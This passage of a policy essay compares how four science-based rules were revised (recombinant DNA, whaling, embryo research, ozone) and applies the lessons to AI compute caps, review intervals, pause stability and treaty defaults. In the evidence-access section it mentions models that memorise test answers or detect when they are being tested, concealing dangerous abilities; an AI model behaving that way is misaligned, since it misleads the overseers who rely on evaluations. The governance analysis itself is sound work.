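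The agency relaxed the guidelines in December 1978 and again in January 1980. By 1982 most experiments needed only basic precautions or were exempt. The advisory committee also considered making the guidelines voluntary but decided against it.

This is the clearest of the four cases in which evidence led to a looser rule. It helped that the guidelines allowed the experiment that could show they were too strict. A complete ban on putting tumour virus genes into bacteria would have prevented the mouse study and left the fear behind the ban untested.

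The case is less reassuring because the scientists who judged the risk belonged to the field that gained from relaxing the rules, and some were founding or advising biotechnology companies. No disaster followed, which suggests that they judged correctly but does not show that the procedure would have caught a mistake. Congress also considered several bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 and passed none. If it had written the 1976 containment levels into law, the agency might not have been able to relax them so quickly.

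### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission regulates whaling through a document called the Schedule. The *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946) requires changes to the Schedule to be based on scientific findings and approved by three quarters of the votes, with one vote per member government. A government that objects in time, normally within 90 days, is exempt from the change while its objection stands.

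The International Whaling Commission did not always follow its scientists' advice. Andresen (1993), in *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission*, judged it partly by how closely its decisions matched that advice. He rated it poorly until the mid-1960s, better until the late 1970s, and worse again after that. In the first period, the Commission failed because it let whalers take too many whales.

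In the 1970s the International Whaling Commission adopted a formula that based catch limits on the maximum sustainable yield, the largest catch that a whale population can replace each year. The Commission's *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling, 1946, Schedule* (2018) still contains it. For a population at the size that produces this yield, the limit was 90% of the yield. The limit dropped by 10% for every 1% by which the population fell short of that size. If the yield was 1,000 whales, the limit was 900 for a population of the right size, 450 for one that was 5% too small, and zero for one that was 10% too small. Scientists could not count whales nearly that precisely, so a small disagreement about numbers could determine whether any hunting was allowed.

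In July 1982 the International Whaling Commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set every commercial catch limit at zero from the 1985/86 season. In the paragraph setting these limits, in its *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, the Commission promised to keep the decision under review "based upon the best scientific advice". By 1990 at the latest, it would assess the effects on whale populations and "consider modification of this provision". The Commission's own history, *The 'moratorium'*, attributes the decision both to scientific uncertainty, which made it hard to agree on catches, and to members' disagreement about whether whaling was acceptable.

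The Commission's Scientific Committee spent about eight years developing a better formula, the Revised Management Procedure. It calculates catches from surveys of whale numbers and records of past hunting, and allows for large errors in both. *The Truth about the Commercial Whaling Moratorium* (Morishita, 2013) cites a fisheries expert on the committee who thought that almost every fishery in the world would have to close if regulators applied the same standard to fish. Minke whales are small and numerous, and even this very cautious formula would allow a catch from some of their populations.

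The committee unanimously recommended the finished formula in 1993, but the Commission did not adopt it that year. The committee's British chairman, Philip Hammond, resigned. In a letter that Morishita reprints, he wrote that the reasons "were nothing to do with science" and asked what use the committee was if the Commission treated its unanimous advice with contempt.

A year later the Commission accepted the formula but did not use it. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (1994) required members to agree first on a wider scheme that included inspectors and observers. Negotiators argued for years over who would pay for them, how to trace whale meat, and whether agreeing to the scheme would mean lifting the ban. In 2005 Japan proposed a version that would have lifted the ban. It needed 39 votes in favour and received 23, with 29 against and five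 abstentions. By 2006 the talks had reached an impasse.

Some countries had meanwhile avoided the ban. Norway and the Soviet Union objected in time, so it does not bind Norway or Russia. Japan also objected but withdrew its objection in stages in 1987 and 1988, under American pressure. Iceland left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation that exempts it. In 2018 Japan proposed a committee on sustainable whaling and a rule that would let a simple majority amend the Schedule. The Commission rejected the plan, and in December Japan announced that it would leave. Japan's statement to the Scientific Committee, Japan (2020), gives 30 June 2019 as the date of withdrawal and 1 July as the date whaling would resume in its own waters.

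The ban on commercial whaling remains in place. Alberts (2026), in *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling*, reports that Antigua and Barbuda and four other countries proposed a resolution in Hobart, Tasmania, that could have led to the return of commercial whaling. Grenada withdrew it on 2 October, the last day of the meeting.

### A broken promise or a change of values

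Japan and its allies regard all this as a broken promise. Morishita, a fisheries scientist who has represented Japan in the Commission, points out that several governments described the ban as temporary before they voted for it. In 1981 the British delegation said that "what we had in mind is a moratorium and not a permanent ban". In Morishita's view, opponents of whaling used the talks on inspection to stop the formula from taking effect, and added a new condition whenever the whaling countries accepted an old one.

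He is right that the talks had that effect, but there was also a real need for inspection. The 1994 resolution records that the Soviet Union had failed to report many of the whales it killed, including blue, humpback and right whales. A formula that sets safe catch limits protects whales only if whalers keep to those limits. Still, some governments opposed any link between finishing the inspection scheme and lifting the ban, and the need for inspectors cannot explain their opposition.

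Other members see a legitimate change of values. The formula can estimate how many whales people can kill without endangering a population, but it cannot determine whether they should kill any. Many voters came to think they should not, and nothing in the 1982 text obliged their governments to vote for a catch just because it was sustainable. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 2018-5* (2018), known as the Florianópolis Declaration, gives the Commission the task of restoring whales to their numbers before industrial whaling, a much more demanding goal than a sustainable hunt. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that it passed with 40 members in favour, 27 against and four abstaining.

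The vote also shows that the change of values was incomplete. Bailey (2008) argues that the norm against commercial whaling never became firmly established, partly because it was ambiguous and because no community of experts formed to support it. *Science and Policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) describes a "battle over values" in which members paid little attention to the more sophisticated scientific advice.

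On a strict reading, the Commission kept its promise of an assessment and a discussion, though it delivered both late. But countries that accepted the ban because they expected science to decide its future had good reason to feel misled. Members who had come to oppose all whaling could have said so openly and tried to change the convention, which still lists the "orderly development of the whaling industry" among its aims. That would have been much harder than leaving a temporary ban in place, and it would probably have failed, because a new convention would have needed the whaling countries' consent.

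### The 14-day limit on embryo research

The 14-day limit also combines a scientific fact with a moral judgement. Around the fifteenth day after fertilisation, a human embryo develops the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. After this stage it almost never splits into twins. In 1979 an American government ethics board suggested 14 days as a limit for embryo research. In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended the same limit, although three of its 16 members published a dissent opposing all research on embryos.

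Parliament put the 14-day limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990. Anyone who keeps an embryo in the laboratory longer than that, or after the primitive streak appears if that is earlier, can go to prison for up to ten years. Other countries, including Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden, also have a 14-day limit in law. The British Act has no schedule for reviewing the limit, and only Parliament can change it.

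For decades the 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the lab hardly restricted researchers, because they could not keep embryos alive for much more than a week. In 2016 two teams, one in Britain and one in the United States, grew them for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the limit. Scientists now had a practical reason to ask for more time. They know little about the third and fourth weeks of development, when many miscarriages and birth defects begin.

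In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories and journals follow, removed research on human embryos beyond 14 days from its list of prohibited work. It set no new limit and called for public discussion in each country. It said specialist committees could consider individual projects where the public and the law supported such research. Some bioethicists objected that the public would find a guideline without any limit harder to trust.

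National laws did not change automatically. The Health Council of the Netherlands recommended a limit of 28 days in 2023, and Britain's fertility regulator did the same in November 2024. Both bodies can only advise, and both countries still had the 14-day limit in 2025. Warnock herself, who died in 2019, had advised against extending the limit because she feared that a change would revive opposition to embryo research as a whole.

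The primitive streak still appears at the same point in development as it did in 1984, so these legislatures did not ignore evidence that the old limit was mistaken. Researchers can now learn more from older embryos. Keeping the limit therefore means giving up more knowledge, but that does not settle how much moral protection a three-week-old embryo deserves.

### Why some rules moved and others stuck

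| | Ozone | Recombinant DNA | Whaling | Embryo research (UK) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert body | Assessment panels | NIH advisory committee | Scientific Committee | Warnock committee, later the fertility regulator |
| Rule | Limits on listed chemicals, 1987 | Containment rules, 1976 | Zero commercial catch, agreed in 1982 | 14-day limit, 1990 |
| Whom it binds | All parties | Institutions with NIH funding | Members that did not opt out | Everyone in the country |
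| What prompts revision | Assessment at least every four years | A proposal at any time | Review due by 1990 | Nothing fixed in advance |
| Who can change it | Two thirds of votes, with a majority in both groups of countries | NIH director | Three quarters of votes | Parliament, by simple majority |
| Outcome | CFC limits cut in 1990 and 1992 | Relaxed from 1978 | Still in force in October 2026 | Still in force in 2025 |

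A scheduled review does not by itself make a rule revisable, since the whaling ban had one and the recombinant DNA guidelines changed without a fixed review date. What happens if the review ends in disagreement matters more. The whaling ban continued. Lifting it would take three quarters of the votes, as imposing it did, so the voting rule favours whatever is already in force. The ban passed in 1982 with 78% of the votes cast for or against it. The 2018 declaration in its favour got 60%, which would not be enough to impose a ban but is far more than its supporters need to keep one.

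If the 1982 text had let the zero limits expire in 1990 unless three quarters of members renewed them, the same voting rule would have favoured the whalers. Finke surveyed eight treaties and found no clear test for ending any of them. The moratorium shows that even a promise of scientific review is a poor substitute for such a test.

A low voting threshold does not guarantee that a rule will be revised. The British Parliament could change its limit on embryo research by a simple majority, but a government would first have to spend time on a controversial bill whose benefits are uncertain and years away. The parties to the Montreal Protocol needed a much larger majority and reached it, because companies could sell substitutes and poorer countries received money. The people who wanted looser rules on recombinant DNA were numerous, respected and already advising the agency that set them. Few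 countries wanted to hunt whales, so most governments had little to gain from helping those that did.

The type of disagreement probably mattered as much as the procedure. The disputes over ozone and recombinant DNA were mainly about how dangerous something was, so experiments and measurements could narrow them. Many opponents of whaling or of research on older embryos would not have changed their minds whatever scientists found. When people disagree about values, more evidence may not change a rule, and that isn't necessarily a failure.

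Four cases cannot show which of these explanations is right. They are famous examples, not a random sample of scientific rules, and they differ in several ways at once. The two rules that changed both had strong support from people who benefited and concerned questions that experiments could answer, so nobody can separate the two effects. Only one of the four rules loosened substantially, and it bound the recipients of one agency's grants, not whole countries. The cases are more useful as counterexamples to general claims. Montreal shows that a binding treaty can keep up with science, and whaling shows that a promised review may not be enough to reopen a ban.

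That second point applies to the draft superintelligence treaty by Scher and colleagues. It requires a review conference every three years, but either the United States or China could block a change to the limits, so a disagreement would leave the ban in place, much as it did with whaling. The treaty's supporters may want that, since an AI ban that lapsed because governments could not agree might be far more dangerous than a lapsed whaling ban. But then they should not tell reluctant countries that a scientific review will decide when the ban ends. They could make a more credible offer by copying the recombinant DNA guidelines and loosening the limits in small steps as supervised experiments test the fears behind them, provided that those experiments can be made safe.

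## Whether revision can keep pace with AI

A revision procedure helps little if AI changes faster than officials can complete it. In the United Nations panel's version of the evidence dilemma, evidence lags so far behind AI development that it may arrive too late for policymakers to act on it. The panel calls the problem "serious but not insurmountable".

Its figures show that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel also reproduces an index from Epoch AI, a research group, that combines about 40 such tests. The leading score on the index has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 a year before that. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

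Events can overtake an expert assessment within months. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. In March 2025 it reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Ten months later, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) updated the tests. The new figures showed a doubling every 131 days since 2023, as Tadepalli (2026) notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. A government planning two years ahead would have expected tasks to become about 11 times longer on the old trend and 48 times longer on the new one. METR had warned of a possible speed-up, but *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out that the warning was based on only six data points. The new trend has weaknesses too, since METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times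 for the rest.

The United Nations panel's report was partly out of date when it appeared. It cited tests in which AI agents beat human researchers at AI engineering tasks of up to two hours but succeeded less often at eight-hour tasks. The panel added that models had improved since those tests, so readers should treat the results as a minimum.

### How a compute threshold ages

A limit on training computation is a substitute for a limit on ability, and better methods let developers do more with the same computation. Suppose that a model of a given ability takes *C*₀ FLOP to train when a law comes into force, and that better algorithms and data divide this amount by *g* each year. To hold ability constant, the limit after *t* years has to be

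*C*₀ ÷ *g*ᵗ.

If the limit stays at *C*₀, developers can build models that would have taken *C*₀ × *g*ᵗ FLOP with the original methods. This larger figure is the effective computation.

Scher and colleagues cite a historical rate of *g* = 3 in support of their draft treaty. At that rate, an unchanged limit permits 3 times the original effective computation after one year and 81 times after four. To keep that increase below a factor of 2, officials have to lower the limit every ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. To offset four years of growth, they would have to lower the treaty's upper limit from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, almost as low as the level below which developers need no permission.

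Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and reviewing the limit at least once a year, because better algorithms would require lowering it. Scher and colleagues proposed the same limit in their draft treaty two years later. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year (*g* = 3), that limit allowed about nine times as much effective computation in 2025 as in 2023.

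More recent evidence suggests that *g* is higher. In February 2026, Anson Ho estimated in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that *g* is about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. If *g* is 10, the limit has to change every 3.6 months to keep the drift below a factor of 2.

Other estimates vary widely. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds about 1.6× per year, but only for models of the same size trained on the same data. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, tracks the least computation any model has needed to reach each level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a median of 10× from individual estimates between 2× and 400×, but warns that the method is unreliable. Tadepalli's October 2026 figure is newer and lower, about 2.5×,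 but it mainly measures the cost of running a model, whereas compute thresholds count the computation used to train one.

The next table gives the effective computation that an unchanged limit would allow, as a multiple of what it allowed at the start.

| Yearly improvement (*g*) | Source | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | Gundlach | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.6 | 17.7 months |
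| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 3 | 9 | 81 | 7.6 months |
| 10 | Epoch AI | 10 | 100 | 10,000 | 3.6 months |
| 60 | MIRI | 60 | 3,600 | 13 million | 2.0 months |

A ban might slow this improvement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that save more computation in larger models. In one comparison, an older design needed 6.3 times as much computation as a modern one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26 times as much at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers who could not train larger models would benefit less from such changes. However, these experiments were tiny by today's standards, and the Epoch AI article attributes much of the progress to better data. A cap on computation would not prevent developers from improving their data.

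The rate could also rise. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code. In 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, AI research done by AI kept accelerating without more chips or more human researchers. Tadepalli stresses that 49% is not the probability of this happening. A review interval that suits *g* = 3 would become too long if *g* kept growing.

### How often officials review the rules

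Few of the procedures described so far are fast enough for the higher estimates of *g*.

| Interval | Where it appears | Drift if *g* = 3 | Drift if *g* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Emergency changes under the draft treaty | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 months | Reviews of precautions in the UK bill | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 1 year | UN panel's reports; reviews under California's SB 53 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 years | Review conferences under the draft treaty | 27 | 1,000 |

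A review also has to lead to a decision, which takes more time. After the Commission adopts an amendment to the EU's threshold, it must allow three to six months for objections. Even the Montreal Protocol's fast procedure takes about a year from proposal to effect. By Ho's estimate, a compute limit would drift by a factor of 10 in that time. Finke points out that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, so governments had time to agree on research first and restrictions later. He doubts that they can do this with AI.

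Legislators could write the expected improvement into the rule. Suppose a limit falls to a third of its value each year unless officials decide otherwise. If *g* is 10, the drift is a factor of 3.3 a year, and officials have about seven months before it reaches a factor of 2. If *g* is 1.6, the limit becomes stricter than intended by a factor of almost 2 each year, and developers have to ask for relief. Officials would still need to measure *g*, but a late review would do less damage. They would also need a way to act between reviews, because progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

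The computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Bengio and colleagues, so a legislature that wants a duty to cover only the few largest models has to keep raising the threshold. Otherwise the duty will soon cover many ordinary models. The EU has to decide what its threshold is for before it can tell whether to raise or lower it.

Limits on hardware become outdated in the same way. The draft treaty lets people keep up to 16 H100 chips without monitoring. At full speed, these chips would take two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If *g* is 10, they could train an equally capable model in 73 days after one year of progress, and in about a week after two. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that limits on computation would probably become unworkable if anyone could train a catastrophically dangerous model on a single consumer chip. This risk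 is the main reason the treaty restricts research, even though the restrictions would hinder science.

### How long a pause can hold

An agreement can become harder to keep even if algorithms don't improve. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that pause AI development while their stocks of chips keep growing. As its stock grows, a country that cheats can catch up sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. At the start of the pause, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, but two years later it would need only 5.7 months.

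In Gan's main example, the countries need at least 6.9 months of warning for cooperation to be worth the cost of monitoring. They have that much warning until month 18.9. If each country does safety research that the other can verify, they have it until month 25.5, and if monitoring costs half as much, until month 31.8. The draft treaty's first review conference, after three years, would come too late in all three cases.

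These numbers come from an illustrative scenario, not from measurements of the United States and China, so the dates are less reliable than the general point. Governments that want a long pause have to keep making cheating easier to detect or less rewarding, or else limit the growth in chips.

### Who holds the evidence

Officials also need evidence to revise a rule, and AI developers hold much of it. The United Nations panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025 and that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models. Government experts mostly see the results companies choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures.

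Tadepalli's study was limited by what outsiders can see. Favaro and Wright had sorted Anthropic's research on its models into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each one. Tadepalli could have used these ratings to estimate how quickly AI was taking over AI research, but only the totals were public, so the estimate had to rely on METR's tests instead. Similarly, the value of *g* is uncertain because companies often do not publish how much computation they used, especially for work after the initial training.

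Access to a model does not guarantee a reliable test result. Some models have memorised the answers to public tests, and some can detect when they are being tested, and their results may conceal a dangerous ability. Barnett recommends that governments make developers report their models' abilities, their incidents and their stocks of chips. He also suggests stationing inspectors permanently at the companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear plants. Inspectors could see how developers produced a test result, which matters when the result might decide whether a product reaches the market.

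### What researchers could learn under a ban

A ban on larger models prevents researchers from gathering some of the evidence that could justify lifting it, but they could still learn a lot from existing models.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes one useful kind of experiment, in which researchers assigned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 to correct misbehaviour in an early version of a slightly stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet could write training data but could not invent new training methods. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 solutions and brought the early version close to the alignment scores of the finished Opus 4.8, which had received far more safety training.

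Under the draft treaty, researchers could repeat this experiment with existing models if the retraining stayed below 10²³ FLOP and inspectors approved any run above 10²². The experiment is encouraging evidence that a weaker model can help correct a stronger one. But the two models scored 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index, and the leading models have recently improved by that much in about seven weeks. Success across such a small gap does not show that the method would work on a superintelligence. The experiment also dealt with faults that researchers already knew how to measure.

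Governments could also count harmful incidents involving existing AI systems. Finke cites a database with 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. A fall in that number would suggest society was coping better with present models, but it would be weak evidence about stronger ones. Someone who wanted to prolong the ban could also stage incidents. Finke adds that a period under restrictions would show how the restrictions affect safety research, which would help governments write better conditions for relaxing them.

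Experts still lack evidence about AI systems more capable than any that exist. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) predicts that the list of permitted activities will grow as scientists understand AI better. It leaves open when a moratorium could safely make an exception for one highly secure, monitored project to build human-level AI. Such a project could supply the missing evidence, but only by building systems close to those the moratorium is meant to prevent.

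### Updates, if-then commitments and expiry dates

A standing panel can report new evidence between its main assessments, without anyone having to predict what kind of evidence will arrive. The United Nations panel plans to update its findings through the year with thematic briefs, and it published the first about two months after the OpenAI incident. But a brief doesn't change any legal duties, so how soon a limit changes still depends on governments.

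An if-then commitment removes much of that delay by fixing the response before the evidence arrives. A treaty might require the limit to fall tenfold within 30 days if independent testers find that a model trained below it helps amateurs make a pathogen. It might also double the limit for models with a particular safeguard if that safeguard withstands paid attackers in three successive trials. A government that expects dangerous models next year and one that expects them in 20 years could both sign, because they don't have to agree on when either condition will be met. Governments already make commitments of this kind in fiscal policy and disaster planning.

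The method's weakness is that someone has to choose the right tests in advance. Barnett argues that nobody knows what abilities a system will have before it is trained, and that researchers cannot easily translate test results into a level of risk. A dangerous ability that the negotiators had not thought of would not trigger any commitment. If-then commitments therefore suit known dangers, such as help with pathogens, better than loss of control, which could take a form that no test covers.

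Some leading developers already use a private version of this method, restricting the release of models that exceed risk thresholds they set themselves. But no standard test or outside body confirms whether a model exceeds those thresholds. A government that wrote these commitments into law would need to appoint independent testers and stop companies from changing the conditions on their own.

An expiry date forces governments to make a decision even if no new evidence appears. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years. The deadline led the two countries to extend the treaty in 2021, days before it was due to end, but could not keep them both cooperating. As Finke recounts, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

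AI developers who expected a ban to expire could stockpile chips and plan larger models in the meantime. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites a warning from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that computing power left unused during an agreement could lead to very fast progress once the agreement ended. Raising the limit in stages would reduce this danger if the law set out the stages before the expiry date.

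### When the experts are deadlocked

Suppose a treaty bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and its council of 30 experts needs 20 votes to act. After two years, 16 members think a limit of 10²⁵ would be safe and 14 disagree. If relaxing the ban takes 20 votes, it stays in place. If renewing it takes 20 votes, it lapses and developers may train models of any size, an outcome that not one member may want. The default determines the result, since the evidence and opinions are the same in both cases. The side that benefits from the default also has little reason to compromise.

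But keeping the same number does not preserve the original restriction. If *g* is 10, the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP now permits 100 times as much effective computation as it did when the treaty began. The 14 cautious members have won the vote, but developers can build more capable models than the 16 would have allowed on the first day. If the limit instead fell to a third of its value each year, the permitted effective computation would still grow about 11-fold over two years of deadlock. Negotiators therefore have to decide whether a deadlock should preserve the number, the level of ability it originally allowed, or neither.

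If the council could not agree, a more moderate default in the treaty could keep the general limit, adjusted for better methods, and allow one supervised experiment slightly above it. The experts would then have new evidence before they voted again. This would help if they disagreed about what a model above the limit could do, but not if they disagreed about how much risk people should accept. This default would also be a poor choice if the experiment itself could cause a catastrophe.

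### Which mistake costs more

People who want experts only to advise worry most that a bad rule will stay in force after the evidence stops supporting it. Governments that have made no binding commitment can change course as soon as they learn something new, which is valuable because AI is changing so fast. This freedom is much less valuable if waiting makes it impossible to act later. Barnett notes that a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, nobody can prove to other countries that every copy is gone. He recommends starting now to track chips and develop ways to monitor them, without halting AI development. A government could accept these measures without deciding whether superintelligence is dangerous, although chip owners would lose some privacy.

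Supporters of a ban until scientists agree consider lifting it too early a worse mistake than lifting it too late. But delay helps only if research lowers the risk, as the earlier formula for the value of waiting showed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* shows that if computation is not growing, a pause that teaches researchers nothing only adds time during which existing models can cause harm. In Gan's model, verified safety research makes agreements last longer and later systems safer. Supporters of a ban therefore have strong reasons to fund such research and protect it from the ban's restrictions.

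The third view, that lawmakers should set binding rules that experts can reopen, tries to keep both mistakes small enough to correct. In the EU, a developer can contest extra duties after six months, and the scientific panel can raise an alert about a model not covered by them. A company can usually survive six months of unnecessary testing, but regulators cannot recall a dangerous model that people have already downloaded. If a developer plans to let anyone download a model, experts would have to raise their concerns before release, when the company holds nearly all the evidence.
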